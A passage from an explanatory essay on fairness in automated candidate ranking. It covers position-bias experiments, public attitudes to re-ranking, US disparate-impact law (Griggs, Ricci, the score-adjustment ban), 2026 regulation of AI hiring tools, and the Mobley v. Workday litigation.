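| By suitability | 12% lower | 19% lower |
| Mostly non-Europeans first | 1% lower | 2% lower |

The candidates were the same in every row, so the differences between rows are technical bias from the display. The order hardly mattered in the conditions with the weakest position bias. But the researchers sorted the conditions by the choices people made, so this comparison doesn't show that a particular change to the screen would have the same effect.

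Order alone can't explain why putting non-Europeans first produced equality rather than an advantage for them. The figures in the first column fit a preference for Europeans of about 12 per cent, which the order raised or lowered by about 10 points.

The preference was mainly about where candidates had studied and worked, rather than their names. Candidates with non-European names but European schools and employers had an 18 per cent chance of selection, compared with 17 per cent for Europeans. Those with foreign schools and employers had a 12 per cent chance. They had also scored slightly lower when raters couldn't see the names of people or organizations, which suggests that unusual wording lowered their scores too. Re-ranking offset this penalty, but people still gave less credit for qualifications from places they didn't know.

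In separate sessions, 12 people with recruiting experience explained their choices aloud. Most read from the top down. One looked first at where candidates had studied, and another thought local candidates would integrate better. Four said that neither rank nor demographic information would affect them. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment's results, although the participants in the experiment were not professional recruiters. Recruiters on a real job would also have more information and more to lose from a bad choice.

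An employer that re-ranks a list should therefore check who gets interviews as well as who appears near the top. Fabris and colleagues recommend showing full profiles by default, with names and institutions shown later. Hiding institutions could remove useful information along with the prejudice, a concern that also arises in the argument over university prestige.

### Whether people accept re-ranking by group

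Applicants may object to a re-ranked list if they can see the scores. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 Americans to rate the fairness of scholarship awards to eight fictional students from two groups, either Black and white or, for comparison, purple and yellow. The top-ranked student got $8,000, the next $7,000 and so on. Some rankings followed the students' grades, and others moved students up or down to balance the groups.

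People strongly preferred rankings that followed the grades, even when this put every member of one group above every member of the other. They were somewhat more willing to accept re-ranking when all the grades were between 90 and 100 than when they ranged from 60 to 100.

The students' race had some effect on whether people rated a ranking by grades as fair. In one version, six students of one race had higher grades than two students of the other. Ninety-two per cent of participants rated the order by grades as fair when the six were Black, compared with 70 per cent when they were white. Some participants may have suspected that white students' higher grades reflected better opportunities, and some mentioned social and economic disadvantage in their comments.

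Participants in the study saw the students' grades but had no information about their schools. The study shows that people treat grades as a fair basis for awards when they have little other information. It doesn't show how they would judge Walt and Ben after learning that Ben's school had no advanced maths.

### Griggs and the diploma requirement

American courts dealt with this problem long before employers used ranking software. Until 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. The company had required a high-school diploma for most of the better jobs since 1955. On the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside the labour department to pass two general aptitude tests.

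In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for some jobs. The court held that a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants is unlawful unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance, whatever the employer intended. According to the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men, and the court noted that Black workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. The company hadn't shown that either requirement was related to the work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing well in the same departments without a diploma.

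The ruling established disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. A structured interview that predicts performance as well as a written test could be such an alternative.

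The Griggs rule does not require an employer to compensate for bad schooling. Ben could argue that the test's four-point error made it a poor measure, but if the test is job-related, the employer may count against him the eight points he lost at school. Hellman's argument about compounding injustice would require more of the employer than this law does.

Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule to decide which disparities deserve attention. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group, and a result below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. The ratio depends heavily on the share of applicants an employer selects. In the earlier model of a biased test, the ratio was 0.67 when the employer took the top half of applicants and about 0.25 when it took the top 1%.

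Pooling results from different jobs can also hide a disparity, as it did in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should calculate the ratio for each job, since the federal guidelines concern individual jobs. A low ratio doesn't show whether the test, the applicants' schooling or the choice of applicants caused it.

### The ban on adjusting scores

Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even if an employer knows that a test understates group B's scores by four points and wants to add those points back. Congress passed it in response to public employment offices that had converted scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery into percentiles within each racial group, so that a Black applicant at the middle of the Black distribution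 got the same score as a white applicant at the middle of the white distribution.

The ban makes no exception for a proven error in the test. The employer can rewrite the questions, use a different test or give the test less weight, but it can't use Ben's membership in group B to correct his score. This is also a problem for learned rankers, because the program in the earlier example of a biased test predicted Ben's performance correctly only when it knew his group. It is unclear whether the ban covers such a prediction, or a step that reorders search results by sex, because the ban was written with employment tests in mind.

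Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) arose from promotion exams that the city of New Haven gave to 118 firefighters. On the lieutenant exam, 58 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 per cent of Black and 20 per cent of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough to be considered for the lieutenant or captain vacancies then open. The city threw out the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit over these disparities, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued.

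The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that an employer may take such a step because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven had evidence of a large disparity, but it didn't have strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had rejected an equally valid alternative.

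The case also bears on the choice of weights in a ranking formula. The written exam counted for 60 per cent of the score and the oral exam for 40, and a different weighting would have brought some Black candidates into consideration. The court saw no evidence that the alternative was equally valid, and suggested that changing the weights after seeing the results could violate the ban on adjusting scores. But it said employers may consider fairness to every race while designing a test. In the example by Asudeh and colleagues, an admissions officer changed the weights after seeing too few women on the list. An employer who wanted to make a similar change would be safer testing the new weights on old data and fixing them before the next vacancy opened.

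### The argument over disparate-impact liability

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that an employer should be held responsible for its own decisions, not for the schools its applicants attended. They point out that groups can have different selection rates for many reasons, and that validating a test may cost more than a small firm can afford. To avoid lawsuits, they argue, firms may drop useful tests or quietly balance their hiring by race, which wrongs the better-qualified people they turn away. In a concurring opinion in Ricci, Justice Antonin Scalia questioned whether a law that pushes employers to consider race is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

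Supporters of the disparate-impact rule reply that it protects merit, because it allows any requirement the employer can show to be job-related. Duke Power's diploma requirement excluded people who could have done the work. Without the disparate-impact rule, an employer could keep a useless requirement indefinitely unless someone proved that the employer meant to discriminate. Intent is even harder to prove when a program produced the scoring formula and nobody at the company knows why certain features raise a candidate's score.

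The objection is strongest when validation is expensive or uncertain, since a firm may then abandon a test that does predict performance. It is much weaker when nobody has ever checked whether a requirement predicts performance. Experts disagree about how well even widely used tests do so, and a firm that says it hires on merit should therefore have some evidence that its measure identifies merit. But supporters can't assume that a disparity means the measure is bad.

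### Regulation in 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and arguing that such liability discourages hiring on merit. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits, but without the commission's power to demand an employer's records. That power matters when the evidence is inside a ranking system.

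Some states and cities have added their own rules:

| Place | Rule | What it means for qualification measures |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employers must publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools | Reports ratios between groups, but doesn't require proof that a measure is job-related |
| California | State discrimination law covers automated hiring, and employers must keep the records for four years | Preserves data that could show how a measure affected applicants |
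| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups | Restricts one specific proxy |
| Connecticut | Employers may not use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim | Leaves them responsible for the measures their software uses |

Connecticut's rule took effect on 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but enforcement has been weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies reported at least 17 possible violations in December 2025. The city's guidance also lets a software company pool data from many employers, which could hide disparities in individual jobs.

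The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It requires the software's makers to use representative training data and examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

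The Act doesn't specify whether an accurate grade that reflects a bad school counts as bias in the data. Existing EU discrimination law comes closer to an answer. It allows a neutral requirement that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage only if the requirement is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. As under Griggs, the employer would have to justify using the grade but wouldn't have to adjust it for the school's quality.

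### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit that began in 2023 could test these rules on ranking software. One plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has a history of anxiety and depression and graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. The plaintiffs allege that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

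No court has yet found that Workday's hiring software ranks anyone unfairly. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed a lawsuit against the company to continue on the theory that it acts as an agent of the employers who use its tools. In May 2025 she provisionally let people over 40 join a collective age discrimination claim. Both rulings concern who can sue and on what grounds.

A ruling from June 2026 bears directly on qualification measures. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it improperly. Workday responded that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at protected traits.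 That response doesn't address the claim about gaps, because work history is a qualification measure that can also reveal an illness.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed nationwide classes and break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the dispute covers three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features on different data, that each customer chooses whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective.

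If customers did configure the tools differently, one employer's results may be little help in judging another's. The plaintiffs would need to know which features each employer used, what scores applicants got, and whether older applicants scored lower than younger ones with similar records. Lin will hear the request to break up the collective on 9 March 2027. If she grants it, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, and few could probably afford an expert analysis of the software.
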